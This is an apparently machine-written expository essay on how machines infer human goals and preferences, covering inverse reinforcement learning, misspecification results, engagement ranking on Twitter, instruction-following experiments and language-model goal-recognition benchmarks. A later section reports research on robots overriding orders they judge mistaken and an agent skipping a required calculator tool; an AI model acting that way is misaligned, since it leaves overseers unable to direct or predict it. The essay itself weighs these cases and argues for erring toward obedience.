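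The man can't supply the missing reliabilities himself, because if he adds, "Believe what I say, not what I do," that is another statement whose reliability is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. They also describe an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

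Looking inside a person's head would raise the same difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against a confident opponent, Bob, and staying in with a very strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his manner that he will win. If Alice ran on a computer program, reading it could reveal which calculation she had made, but only to someone who already knew which part of the program represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

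An observer should still consider what the man says. His claim would have strong support if he had also given a neighbour the key to the cake cupboard. People find giving away the key convincing because they know about temptation and assume he feels it too.

### Perfect prediction is not enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a more practical version of the argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He makes the problem as easy as he can by giving the machine unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks even this problem is wide open.

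His argument starts with the machine's purpose. A machine that only has to do a task as well as a person can copy her, but to do better, it needs a model of her mistakes to distinguish the actions it should keep from those it should correct.

Accurate prediction, the usual test of a model, doesn't show which of the man's actions are mistakes. A perfect model would predict to the minute when he eats cake, and a machine that followed it would eat cake at that time too, because nothing in the table marks his behaviour as a mistake. Christiano adds that people's departures from rationality are not just random noise, so describing them all is probably no easier than describing everything people do. A biologist asked what the brain is optimising might well answer "reproductive success", but people don't want a household robot to pursue that goal.

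Asking the person questions does not avoid this problem. Christiano has in mind machines that can ask them, but a table of everything the person would do already includes her answer to every question. The machine would still have to decide when to rely on her answers over her actions.

However much the person helps the machine here, it still needs a standard for what counts as helping her. The inference ceiling in the block game was different, because a person could get past it by choosing her move with the robot in mind.

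Christiano's argument seems strongest for decisions where people have no agreed standard of success, such as how to run a city. It is weaker where mistakes are easy to recognise. For example, a shopper who picks up the wrong can and puts it back has shown, on any ordinary view of shopping, that picking it up was a mistake.

### How wrong a model of a person can be

Any model of a person will be somewhat wrong, so it helps to know which errors are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines whether a learner with unlimited data would still learn a good reward function if it assumed one model while the person followed another.

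A learner that assumes people act perfectly has no guarantee once that assumption fails in any way. Assuming noisy-rational choice is safer, because the learner will still find the best behaviour if the person takes each available action sometimes and the best one most often, whatever the exact pattern of her mistakes. The man with the cake doesn't meet this condition if he really wants to be healthy, since he takes the worse action nearly every night.

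If the learner must also correctly rank all the other ways of behaving, the only error the noisy-rational model can tolerate is a wrong β. A wrong β did mislead the helper in the kitchen, but he had seen only one reach and already knew how much each goal was worth. A learner that knows the whole policy can make up for a wrong β by rescaling every reward by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

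Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then asked how large the resulting errors could be. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every policy in the same order. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or about how actions change the world, it can't guarantee that the distance between the learned and true reward functions is below 0.5, at which the two are nearly unrelated.

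The example of the woman in the hall shows how such a small error can matter. Suppose going into the kitchen is worth 9,000, taking the honey −9,990, and going back without it −10,000. With γ at 0.9, fetching the honey is still worth 9 and walking in and out is still worth 0, so an observer who assumes 0.9 could infer these rewards. But if the true γ is 0.89, one trip in and out is worth 9,000 − 8,900, or 100. A robot that used these rewards with the correct γ would walk in and out of the kitchen forever instead of fetching the honey.

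The theorems cover the worst case over all possible reward functions, including ones that a sensible designer would exclude, such as a reward of 9,000 for walking through a door. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the candidates might avoid some of the problem. But the designer has to be sure that the restricted set still contains the true reward function, so the guarantee would depend on her assumptions about what people want as well as on the data.

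Errors in other parts of the model can also do harm. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), who found that being wrong about what else the person could have done can be catastrophic. For example, a robot that doesn't know the shop was out of fruit may wrongly conclude that a person who bought cake prefers it to fruit.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the two problems together. Another paper by Skalse and Abate, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), looks at people whose preferences change as a temptation gets closer, one way to describe weak willpower. It found that these people's behaviour generally does not reveal enough about their reward functions to determine what would be best for them.

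### Learning how people go wrong

Researchers can also build particular human failings into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider someone walking to a vegetarian café past a doughnut shop. She may give in when she gets close, although she set out for the café. If she knows her weakness, she may take a longer route that avoids the shop. A noisy-rational model does not readily explain the longer route, but under a model that includes temptation, it is evidence that she would rather not eat doughnuts. So a machine can use behaviour to distinguish taste from weakness once someone has built that weakness into its model.

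In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether machines could learn people's failings from data. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, and trained a neural network to imitate how each one planned. Because of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the network needed more than observed behaviour. In one version, the researchers included some tasks in which the person's rewards were already known. In the other, they started by assuming that the person was close to rational and adjusted from there.

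Learning the planner could give better estimates of rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated a planner, and using it instead of an exact one lost far more accuracy than was gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need to combine learning with built-in knowledge of human biases.

More powerful networks might reduce the loss from approximate planning, but the method would still need one of the two starting assumptions. The assumption that people are close to rational is also likely to be wrong in the cases where a helper would be most useful.

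### Narrow tasks

Defenders of inverse reinforcement learning reply that most machines do not need to learn everything a person wants. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described a method that performs nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

The method assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of things the machine can measure. For a driver, these might be speed, distance from other cars and time spent in the right-hand lane. If the machine's average for each of these is close to hers, its total reward must also be close to hers, whatever weights she gives them. The machine therefore doesn't need to work out which of the many sets of weights that would explain her driving is the right one.

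This reply is convincing for tasks that people already do well. Christiano accepts it too, and says that simple models of error have been good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. Robots in factories and kitchens could be very useful without anyone solving the general problem. But the method gives the machine no reason to depart from what the expert does, so a machine that learned housekeeping from the man would serve him cake every night. A task that looks narrow can also have broad effects. For example, choosing which posts to show people who spend hours a day reading them affects what they know and how they feel about their neighbours.

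### What Twitter users clicked and what they said they wanted

Twitter ranked posts largely by predicting which ones each user would engage with, for example by liking or replying. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the results with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected about ten tweets from the top of each user's personalised timeline, plus about ten that the user would have seen if Twitter had simply shown the latest tweets from the accounts she followed. Each user then answered questions about the tweets, including whether she wanted to see tweets like them.

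Anger appeared in 62 percent of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, compared with 52 percent of those in the chronological timeline. Hostility toward the other political side appeared in 46 percent, compared with 38 percent. Users said the political tweets the algorithm chose made them feel worse about the other side, and they wanted these tweets somewhat less than the chronological ones.

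Across all kinds of tweets, however, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. Engagement seems to have usually been a fair guide to what people wanted, but a poor one for angry political tweets, which people may reply to because they can't stand them. Defenders of modest assumptions would expect roughly this pattern, though not that the exception would be politics.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers, since users tended to ask for fewer tweets from the other political side. It is hard to say which ranking served them better. Someone who says she wants calm news and then spends an hour arguing might be weak-willed, or she might enjoy arguing and not like to admit it.

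A ranking system also influences the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann warn about a machine that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they really like the product. Similarly, a timeline full of angry posts could provoke replies that the system then treats as evidence of a preference for angry posts.

In an earlier paper on Twitter, *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021), Milli, Belli and Hardt gave special weight to a rarely used button that let users ask to see a kind of post less often. They treated pressing it as much more direct evidence of what a user valued than liking or replying, and used it to work out how much each of those actions should count. They acknowledged that the designer has to decide what counts as value, because they could not have learned from any amount of click data that the button should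 be trusted.

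## What instructions add and where they mislead

A woman who asks a robot for help is often working on the same task herself. She may say "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" and then start walking. The robot can infer what she wants from her words and her movements together, as long as it can estimate how likely she would be to say those words for each goal she might have.

### Four gems and a blue door

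*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) does this for a maze game in which a human and a robot work together to fetch one of four gems. Some gems lie behind coloured doors, and each door opens only with a key of the same colour. The robot can carry keys and open doors, but only the human can pick up a gem.

In one maze, the human can walk straight to the green gem. The red gem is closest to a red door, and the yellow and blue gems are closest to a blue door. She asks the robot to unlock the blue door. If she wanted the green gem, she would have no reason to ask, and if she wanted the red one, she would ask for the red door. Her request fits yellow and blue equally well.

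Her next steps can separate those two. With g for the gem, u for her words and a for a step she takes,

P(g | u, a) ∝ P(g) × P(u | g) × P(a | g)

where ∝ means that the robot still has to scale the results so that they add up to 1. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which each gem starts at 0.25:

| Gem she wants | Chance that she asks for the blue door | Chance that she then steps toward the blue gem | Belief after the request | Belief after the step |
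|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Yellow | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Red | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Green | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

If she had said nothing, the same step would have raised the belief in blue to only 0.40. A second such step brings it to 0.90 with the request and 0.54 without it.

If a person has forgotten where the blue gem is, she may ask for the wrong door and also walk the wrong way. A robot that multiplies the likelihoods of her request and her movements will count this one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

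Ying and colleagues' program estimates how likely an instruction is by first working out the best joint plan for each gem. It picks out the steps the robot would have to carry out, such as handing over a key, and ignores ordinary walking. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, then estimates how likely a person would be to express those steps in the words of the instruction. This supplies the grounding function that the choice model took as given. But GPT-3 only had to match short commands to English sentences, and was given seven examples. The designers supplied the maze, the four possible goals and the list of actions worth mentioning.

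To test the program, Ying and colleagues showed 120 people animations of 20 scenes, ten scenes each. Half of the people also saw the human's instruction. The animation paused several times, and at each pause they marked every gem they thought the pair might be after. The table gives the average probability that people and the program assigned to the true gem:

| | At the start | Halfway | At the end |
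|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw the instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People who did not | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Program with the instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Program without it | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The instruction was most informative before anyone had moved, when it typically narrowed the possible goals from four gems to one or two. By the end it made almost no difference, because the pair's actions had revealed the goal. The early information is still a large benefit to a helper, since there is little left to help with by the end. People who saw the instruction also agreed more with one another.

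The program's answers correlated with people's at 0.96 when both had the instruction and 0.93 when neither did. These figures are slightly less impressive than they look, because a program that ignored the instruction still reached 0.87 against people who had seen it. The scenes also favored the method. Ying and colleagues wrote each instruction to fit a sensible course of action, and they found in informal trials that a human who stood idle for a few extra moments could disrupt the inference.

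### Which red key?

The program in the gem experiment watched the pair from outside. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) put the program inside the robot, which required changing the calculation. An onlooker can treat the robot's moves as evidence of the shared plan, but the robot can't treat its own moves that way. If it has been standing still, it might infer that the plan doesn't need it and keep standing still. Their program, CLIPS, therefore learns only from what the human says and does.

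CLIPS then picks the action expected to get the human to her goal most efficiently, given how likely each goal is. This lets it help while her goal is still uncertain. In one maze with two red doors, the human asks it to unlock "the red door." One leads to both the blue and green gems, so CLIPS unlocks that one.

Other instructions didn't fully specify which objects the human needed, or how many. One human asked for a red key when there were three, and CLIPS picked the one that fitted the route she was taking. Another asked for one red key when she needed two, and CLIPS brought both. In a simulated household, a human laid three plates on a table and asked for forks and knives without saying how many.

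Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with programs that used only the words, only the actions, or the literal meaning of the instruction. They also tested GPT-4V, a language model from 2023 that could read images, and 100 people. These are the results for 30 maze problems:

| | Probability given to the true goal | Precision in choosing keys and doors | Length of the joint plan, compared with CLIPS |
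|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| Literal reading, done the quickest way | – | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |

Precision here is the share of the chosen keys and doors that were right. Words were much more useful than actions on these problems, but reading them literally lost much of their value. The words-only program did better than the literal one because it inferred what plan would have led the speaker to say them. In the household, where the human had more possible goals, adding actions to words raised the probability of the true goal from 0.37 to 0.63.

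The comparison with GPT-4V is out of date, and it gave the model only the final frame of each scene and no worked examples. A more lasting limitation is that CLIPS evaluates every possible goal in turn. This is easy with four gems or a dozen household tasks, but infeasible with everything a person might want in a kitchen.

A robot can also fill a gap in an instruction by comparing what the speaker does with what the robot would have done. *Masked IRL* (2025) pairs the instruction "Stay away", which omits what to stay away from, with a demonstration in which the person steers the robot's arm around a table. A language model compares this path with the shortest one and can supply the missing words, "from the table". The demonstration alone would not show whether the person cared about the table or just preferred wide curves.

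### What to do now and what is good

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, distinguish instructions from descriptions and ask which a helpful speaker should choose. "Bring me the honey" is an instruction about what the robot should do. "I like the things I use every day to be within reach" is a description of what is good, and it will still be useful after the woman runs out of honey.

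Their example is a guide advising a tourist who wants to pick mushrooms. The tourist can see one patch, with three kinds of mushroom, and may visit others later that the guide can't see. An instruction names a mushroom to pick. If that mushroom is missing from a later patch, a literal-minded tourist picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "spotted mushrooms are worth +1", and the tourist can apply it anywhere. If H is the number of patches the tourist will visit, called the horizon, the average value of a statement per patch is

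U = (1/H) × value in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × expected value in a later patch

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "pick the spotted red one" is worth 2.0 in this patch and 0.2 in a later one, while "spotted mushrooms are good" is worth 1.2 in each:

| Patches to visit | Instruction | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 1.2 |

Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. With one patch to visit, instructions did best, and their advantage grew with the number of mushrooms in the patch. With a long horizon, the speaker's best choice was to describe green mushrooms, although the visible patch had none, because greenness mattered most elsewhere.

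A listener can also learn more from an instruction than which mushroom to pick. If the guide says "pick the spotted red one", the tourist may infer that spots are good. But if the guide was thinking only of this patch, that mushroom may just have been the best of a poor selection. A shorter companion paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), simulated listeners who assumed a longer horizon than the speaker had in mind. These listeners generalised too far and did worse than literal ones. Milli and Dragan had found the same risk in treating someone as a teacher when she isn't one.

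The remedy is to treat the speaker's horizon as another unknown. A speaker is probably thinking of the present patch when giving an instruction and further ahead when giving a description, so the form of the statement is evidence of how widely it applies.

In Sumers and colleagues' experiment, 99 people played the guide and advised 28 tourists each, choosing from menus of instructions and descriptions. They mostly gave instructions to tourists with a horizon of one, meaning one patch to visit, and descriptions to tourists with a horizon of two or four. The researchers then gave these 2,772 statements to simulated listeners and measured how well each listener would do in later patches. The literal listener averaged 0.79 per patch, and the listener that inferred the horizon averaged 0.94. Listeners that assumed a fixed horizon averaged 0.83 and 0.91.

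A listener that knew the true horizon scored 0.93, very slightly less than the one that had to guess it. Knowing more should not make a listener worse, so the speakers can't have chosen what to say exactly as the model assumes. One difference was that they preferred true descriptions even when an exaggeration would have got the tourist better mushrooms. A robot could therefore draw firmer conclusions from what such people say than the model allows.

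### Showing and telling

A person can also teach by demonstration. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) compared this with teaching in words. A learner had eight seconds to steer a character around a screen and collect coloured shapes, some of which added points and some of which subtracted them. A teacher who could see the values then either sent messages or played the same round while the learner watched. Each pair did this ten times. Some teachers could see the colours and shapes on the learner's screen, and others saw only the values.

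| How the learner was taught | Average final score |
|---|---|
| In words, by a teacher who saw the colours and shapes | 100 |
| By demonstration, by a teacher who saw them | 98 |
| By demonstration, by a teacher who did not | 105 |
| In words, by a teacher who did not | 59 |
| No teacher | 59 |

Players who could see the values themselves averaged 168. When teachers couldn't see what the learners saw, their words didn't help learners on average. These teachers resorted to describing places and particular objects, such as "top left corner is the best", which didn't help in the next round. Demonstrators needed no shared vocabulary, because they collected the valuable objects and the learners could see what those objects looked like.

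Learners who watched a demonstration tended to pick up the broad rule that circles are good, but only learners whose teachers could name the features gave the right weight to the best combination of features, such as pink circles.

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) followed this up with rules of varying difficulty. An easy rule might be that blue objects are good, and a harder one that filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are good and everything else is bad. Teaching in words worked better than demonstration overall, and its advantage grew as the rules got harder. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. In a second experiment, hiding the features from the teachers again made teaching in words much less effective but had little effect on demonstration. Simulated agents showed the same trade-off in *Characterizing tradeoffs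 between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), where demonstration worked better on easy tasks and language on hard ones.

Better demonstrations might have narrowed the gap. About 75 percent of the demonstrations in the second experiment achieved the highest possible score, but playing for the highest score is not always a good way to teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), whose coloured-tile study Milli and Dragan later used, people who were teaching retraced their steps 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just playing. Eight seconds of play left little time to retrace steps.

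These results support the weaker of LaCroix's claims, that language is highly valuable for alignment, but only where the speaker and the machine can refer to the same features. A robot that sorts jars by weight and barcode can't tell which jar "the amber one" refers to. Sumers and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a teacher could start with demonstrations to convey the general idea and then correct the details in words.

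### When the speaker is mistaken or out of date

All these teachers knew the right answer because it was on their screens. People who give a machine instructions may not know their own preferences so precisely. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) had people convey their attitude to risk to an AI system that would make choices for them. The system learned either from their past choices or from instructions they wrote, and they were paid for writing good ones. About half of them conveyed their preferences better through their choices, a quarter did better through instructions, and for a quarter it made no difference, so a designer can't assume that either source is better for everyone.

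A speaker can also be wrong about the situation. In the maze, suppose the human wants the red gem but thinks it is behind the blue door. She asks the robot to unlock that door, and the robot concludes that she wants the yellow or the blue gem. A literal robot would only open the wrong door, but a robot that infers goals may also try to help her reach the wrong gem. To avoid this, the second robot would need to consider what she believes, as the onlooker did when Ben picked up the anchovies. Ying and colleagues note that real speakers may also leave out an important step, or ask for a step in a plan that isn't the best one.

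Instructions also go out of date, often without anyone cancelling them. If there is a 10 percent chance each month that the woman stops wanting honey at breakfast, the chance that an instruction from a year ago has held throughout is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent. A robot that stores her instruction without its date will follow it as confidently as on the first day.

Someone can also have a preference that doesn't apply in a particular situation. Say the woman has told her robot to sweeten everything with honey, and a friend is bringing a six-month-old baby, for whom honey is unsafe. The woman hasn't changed her mind about honey, but the robot should keep it out of the baby's food. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether AI assistants can handle such cases. Each item combines one stored preference and one request with two situations, one where the preference should guide the answer and one where the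 assistant should set it aside. The test also distinguishes assistants that tell the user they are setting the preference aside from those that do so silently. Both may recommend the same thing, but the user has a chance to object only if told.

### When inferring beats obeying

If instructions can be wrong, a robot might do better by treating each one as evidence and then doing what it thinks the person really wants. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out when this pays. In their model, a person who knows what is good gives the robot an order in each round, but sometimes gives the wrong one. The robot sees the order and decides whether to follow it. The advantage of deciding for itself is

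Δ = E[R(what the robot does) − R(what she ordered)]

where R is her reward function and E means the average. A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero, so it can never do better than her orders.

Here is a small example. Every morning a woman orders honey or jam. She always prefers the same one, but she sometimes asks for the other by mistake. The robot starts with no idea which she prefers. One robot always obeys, and the other serves whichever she has ordered more often, counting today's order. These are the chances that each serves the right thing:

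| Orders so far | Obeys, orders 80% reliable | Infers, orders 80% reliable | Obeys, orders 60% reliable | Infers, orders 60% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Very many | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Milli and colleagues proved this in general. A robot that has the right model of the person and makes the best use of it does at least as well as an obedient robot in every round, and the two do equally well only if the person's orders are always right. A less reliable person gains more in the end, but the robot learns less from her orders, so the gain takes longer to arrive. After five mornings, the woman whose orders are 60 percent reliable has gained 0.08 of an eventual 0.40, while the more reliable woman has gained 0.14 of an eventual 0.20.

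To get this gain, people must accept that the robot becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows an order only when that order is the best one.

### How a wrong model reverses the advantage

The proof requires the robot to have the right model. Suppose the woman never makes a mistake, but asks for jam on the one morning in five when her sister comes to breakfast. An obedient robot now gets it right every time. A robot that can't represent the sister sees the woman order honey four times in five, just as it would if she always wanted honey and ordered wrongly one time in five. It settles on honey and is wrong whenever the sister comes, so disobedience, which gained 0.20 before, now loses 0.20.

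In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the person cared about ten features of each option. A robot that was missing some of these features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot that also considered features the person didn't care about obeyed too often, but it still did better than the one that always obeyed. The extra features let it find a reason for more of the person's orders, so it was less likely to dismiss one as a mistake. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

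A wrong idea of how reliable the person is can be less serious. Some robots adopt whichever reward function makes her orders most likely, without using any prior beliefs. Such a robot acts the same way whatever reliability β it assumes, since β only rescales the rewards. The robot that would be best with a perfect model does use its prior beliefs, and a wrong β can change what it does. Milli and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the simpler robot.

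The simpler robot also follows the first order it receives, unless no reward function it considers could make that order the best one. It can use this to check its own model. For example, it could obey the first ten orders and check whether it would have chosen the same action from each order alone. If it often would not have, its model is missing something and it should keep obeying. In simulation, this check reduced the losses from missing features and did no long-run harm when none were missing. However, it would not have detected the sister, because a liking for jam explains any single order for jam.

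### The case for obeying anyway

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Their main reason is that a robot's model of something as complicated as a person is almost certain to be wrong.

The breakfast example suggests another reason, which is that the woman can easily correct an obedient robot's mistakes by giving a different order. Suppose the other robot has counted 80 orders for honey and 20 for jam, and she then stops liking honey. She will have to ask for jam on 61 mornings in a row before it serves her any. It treats each request for jam as another mistake on her part, as do all the robots in the model that assume her tastes never change. A better design would give more weight to recent orders, but it would still have to guess how quickly people change their minds.

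People also need to know what a machine will do. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) discusses an AI agent that is required to use a calculator tool but does an easy sum itself. The answer may well be right, and the agent has saved time, but the developer may have required the calculator so that every sum would be reliable. She has no clear way to tell the agent which of her instructions are binding and which are only advice.

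None of this supports obeying every order from everyone. In an example from Milli and colleagues, a self-driving car should let its owner take over if she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. A designer can allow for such cases without letting the machine question every order. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes a machine that refuses a fixed list of commands, one that refuses when the expected outcome crosses a threshold, and one that learns from experience which commands to question. It calls the fixed list simple but not very robust. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) adds that how far a machine may depart from its instructions should depend on how much autonomy it has.

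The robot in Milli and colleagues' model can only obey or disobey, but a real one could also ask questions. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking assistant that combines what a person says with what she does, and asks a question only when it expects the answer to be worth the interruption. At breakfast, the robot could ask, "You usually have honey. Did you mean jam?" The answer would tell it that morning whether the order was a slip. If the woman mentioned her sister, the robot would also learn what was missing from its model.

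## How present AI systems read actions, instructions and pointing

A robot that asks a woman whether she meant jam must already know how people ask and answer questions. Present AI systems learn most of this from text. A large language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, much of it about people pursuing goals and communicating with each other. A story might say that a woman pointed at a shelf, that her husband brought the tea, and that she sighed because she had wanted the honey. The story connects a signal with the situation, the response and what the woman wanted, and a machine needs this kind of data to learn what signals stand for.

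Developers then train the model on signals that people produce to teach it. They show it instructions paired with good responses, so that it carries out a request instead of just continuing the text. They ask people which of two answers is better and fit a reward function to the choices, usually with the noisy-rational formula. Some developers also write principles and have a model judge answers against them.

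Neither apes nor the early inverse reinforcement learning programs learned this way. An ape sees a gesture without narration. Designers give a classical program only a record of actions and the goals to consider. A language model could therefore become good at reading instructions without much practice at reading actions, the reverse of what most of the Leipzig apes showed. Or it could learn both skills from the same stories.

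### Assumptions learned from text

Stuart Armstrong helped prove that behaviour alone can't reveal the goals of someone who makes mistakes, and he later suggested that language models could supply the missing assumptions. Stuart Russell had questioned whether the proof mattered in practice. When the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat the computer Deep Blue in a game in 1997, Russell argued, nobody sensible would have said that he was trying to lose and had failed. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but when he tried to lose to his young daughter, he sometimes won because she missed the chance he had left her. An observer can tell the two cases apart only by knowing what a public match or a game with a child usually means to people.

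Armstrong tried the idea on GPT-3. He described Kasparov making a slightly weak queen move, first against Deep Blue for $700,000 and then against a young daughter he wanted to encourage. GPT-3's answer was that Kasparov definitely wanted to win the first game, and that in the second he probably cared more about his daughter enjoying herself.

A few prompts about a famous man show only that the idea might work. One reader who repeated them got the same answers from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, but the original GPT-3 produced many kinds of unhelpful text. Perhaps the original had learned the same assumptions but could not apply them reliably without the further training.

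*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) turns a similar idea into a procedure. A language model proposes several hypotheses about what a person wants and says how likely each one is. For each hypothesis, it then estimates how likely the person would be to take each available action. After seeing what she does, the program updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. (The program in the gem maze gave its language model a smaller job, judging only how likely a person was to say something.)

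The procedure might work as follows for the man who eats cake every night, using invented numbers. The program starts with a probability of 0.50 that he wants to give up cake. The language model estimates that he would eat it on a given night with probability 0.60 if he wanted to give it up, and 0.95 if he simply liked it. After he eats one slice, the probability that he wants to give it up falls to 0.39. The next day he gives a neighbour the key to the cake cupboard. If the model puts the chance of that at 0.30 if he wants to give up cake and 0.01 if he simply likes it, the probability that he wants to give it up rises to 0.95.

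The impossibility result still holds, because these estimates came from what people have written about temptation, not from watching this man. They could be wrong about him. But they are the assumptions his friends would use, and nobody had to specify them for the machine.

### What a log of actions reveals

In the simplest test of reading actions, a model gets a list of someone's actions and has to pick the person's goal. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) used standard planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages by truck. Each model received the rules, the starting position, an average of about 14 possible goals, and a random selection of the actions in the plan, but no examples to learn from. For comparison, a conventional program worked out which actions each goal requires and counted how many of them were in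 the selection.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles in which the true goal was among those the model ranked highest:

| Share of actions shown | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 45 | 59 | 69 | 87 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 | 69 | 77 | 86 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 37 | 45 | 55 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 32 | 36 | 38 | 45 |

The early scores make the language models look better than they are, because the models could name many goals at once. After seeing a tenth of the actions, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, named almost five goals as equally likely on average, while the conventional program named 1.3. How the scores change as more of the plan is shown is more informative. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it, so it was presumably judging by which goals sounded plausible. GPT-OSS-20B made good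 use of the extra evidence.

Oddly, GPT-OSS-20B beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time of the test. GPT-OSS-20B also generated roughly six to nine times as much text per puzzle. The prompt told every model to give its scores before its explanation, so GPT-5.4 may have given its scores before working through the actions. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether asking for the reasoning first would help.

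People's own logs are messier, and sometimes they don't show the goal. In *Small Models, Big Results*, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) had models describe what someone was trying to do on a website or phone from screenshots and taps. If someone wants to delete all emails from a certain sender but finds none, the log shows only the search. Someone who books a flight may have chosen it for its price or its departure time, and the log may not show which. In earlier work that Cohen and colleagues cite, different people's descriptions of the same log matched only 80 percent of the time for websites and 76 percent for phones, so we shouldn't expect a model to do much better.

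Small models did best when they first summarised each step and then inferred the goal from the summaries. Asking them for the person's intention at every step made them speculate too much. The researchers therefore gave the models a separate space for their guesses and discarded them.

### Preferences shown and preferences stated

Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptArena*, came close to comparing actions and words directly. Their 480 tasks involved shopping, a discussion forum and maps. A typical request was to find out how long a journey would take, without saying whether the user drives or cycles. In some conditions, the agent received past sessions in which the user's actions showed their preferences, such as looking up cycling routes. In others, it received the preferences in words, either as a complete profile or as only those the task required.

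| Tasks completed | No information about the user | Preference inferred from past sessions | Complete profile in words | Relevant preference in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8% | 16% | 68% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 13% | 51% | 71% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 12% | 42% | 63% |
| Qwen-3-VL-32B | 7% | 10% | 25% | 41% |

Every model benefited far more from a stated preference than from one it had to infer from behaviour. The behaviour did contain evidence of the preference, since two people who looked at 60 of the raw sessions identified it about 86 percent of the time.

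But the second column is weak evidence of how well Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.4 can read actions, because neither model read any. A search program picked the two past sessions that seemed most relevant, and GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, summarized what they revealed. The larger model saw only that summary. A mistake by the search program or by GPT-5-nano would therefore count against every model in the table. The past sessions also came from an AI agent told to have certain preferences, such as for driving, rather than from people going about their lives.

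When a strong model reads the history itself, it does much better. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a log of 3,051 actions an invented user had taken on a phone, followed by requests such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The log shows which restaurant is the usual one, but it can't show the time or the number of guests, so the agent has to ask a simulated user, who answers questions but volunteers nothing.

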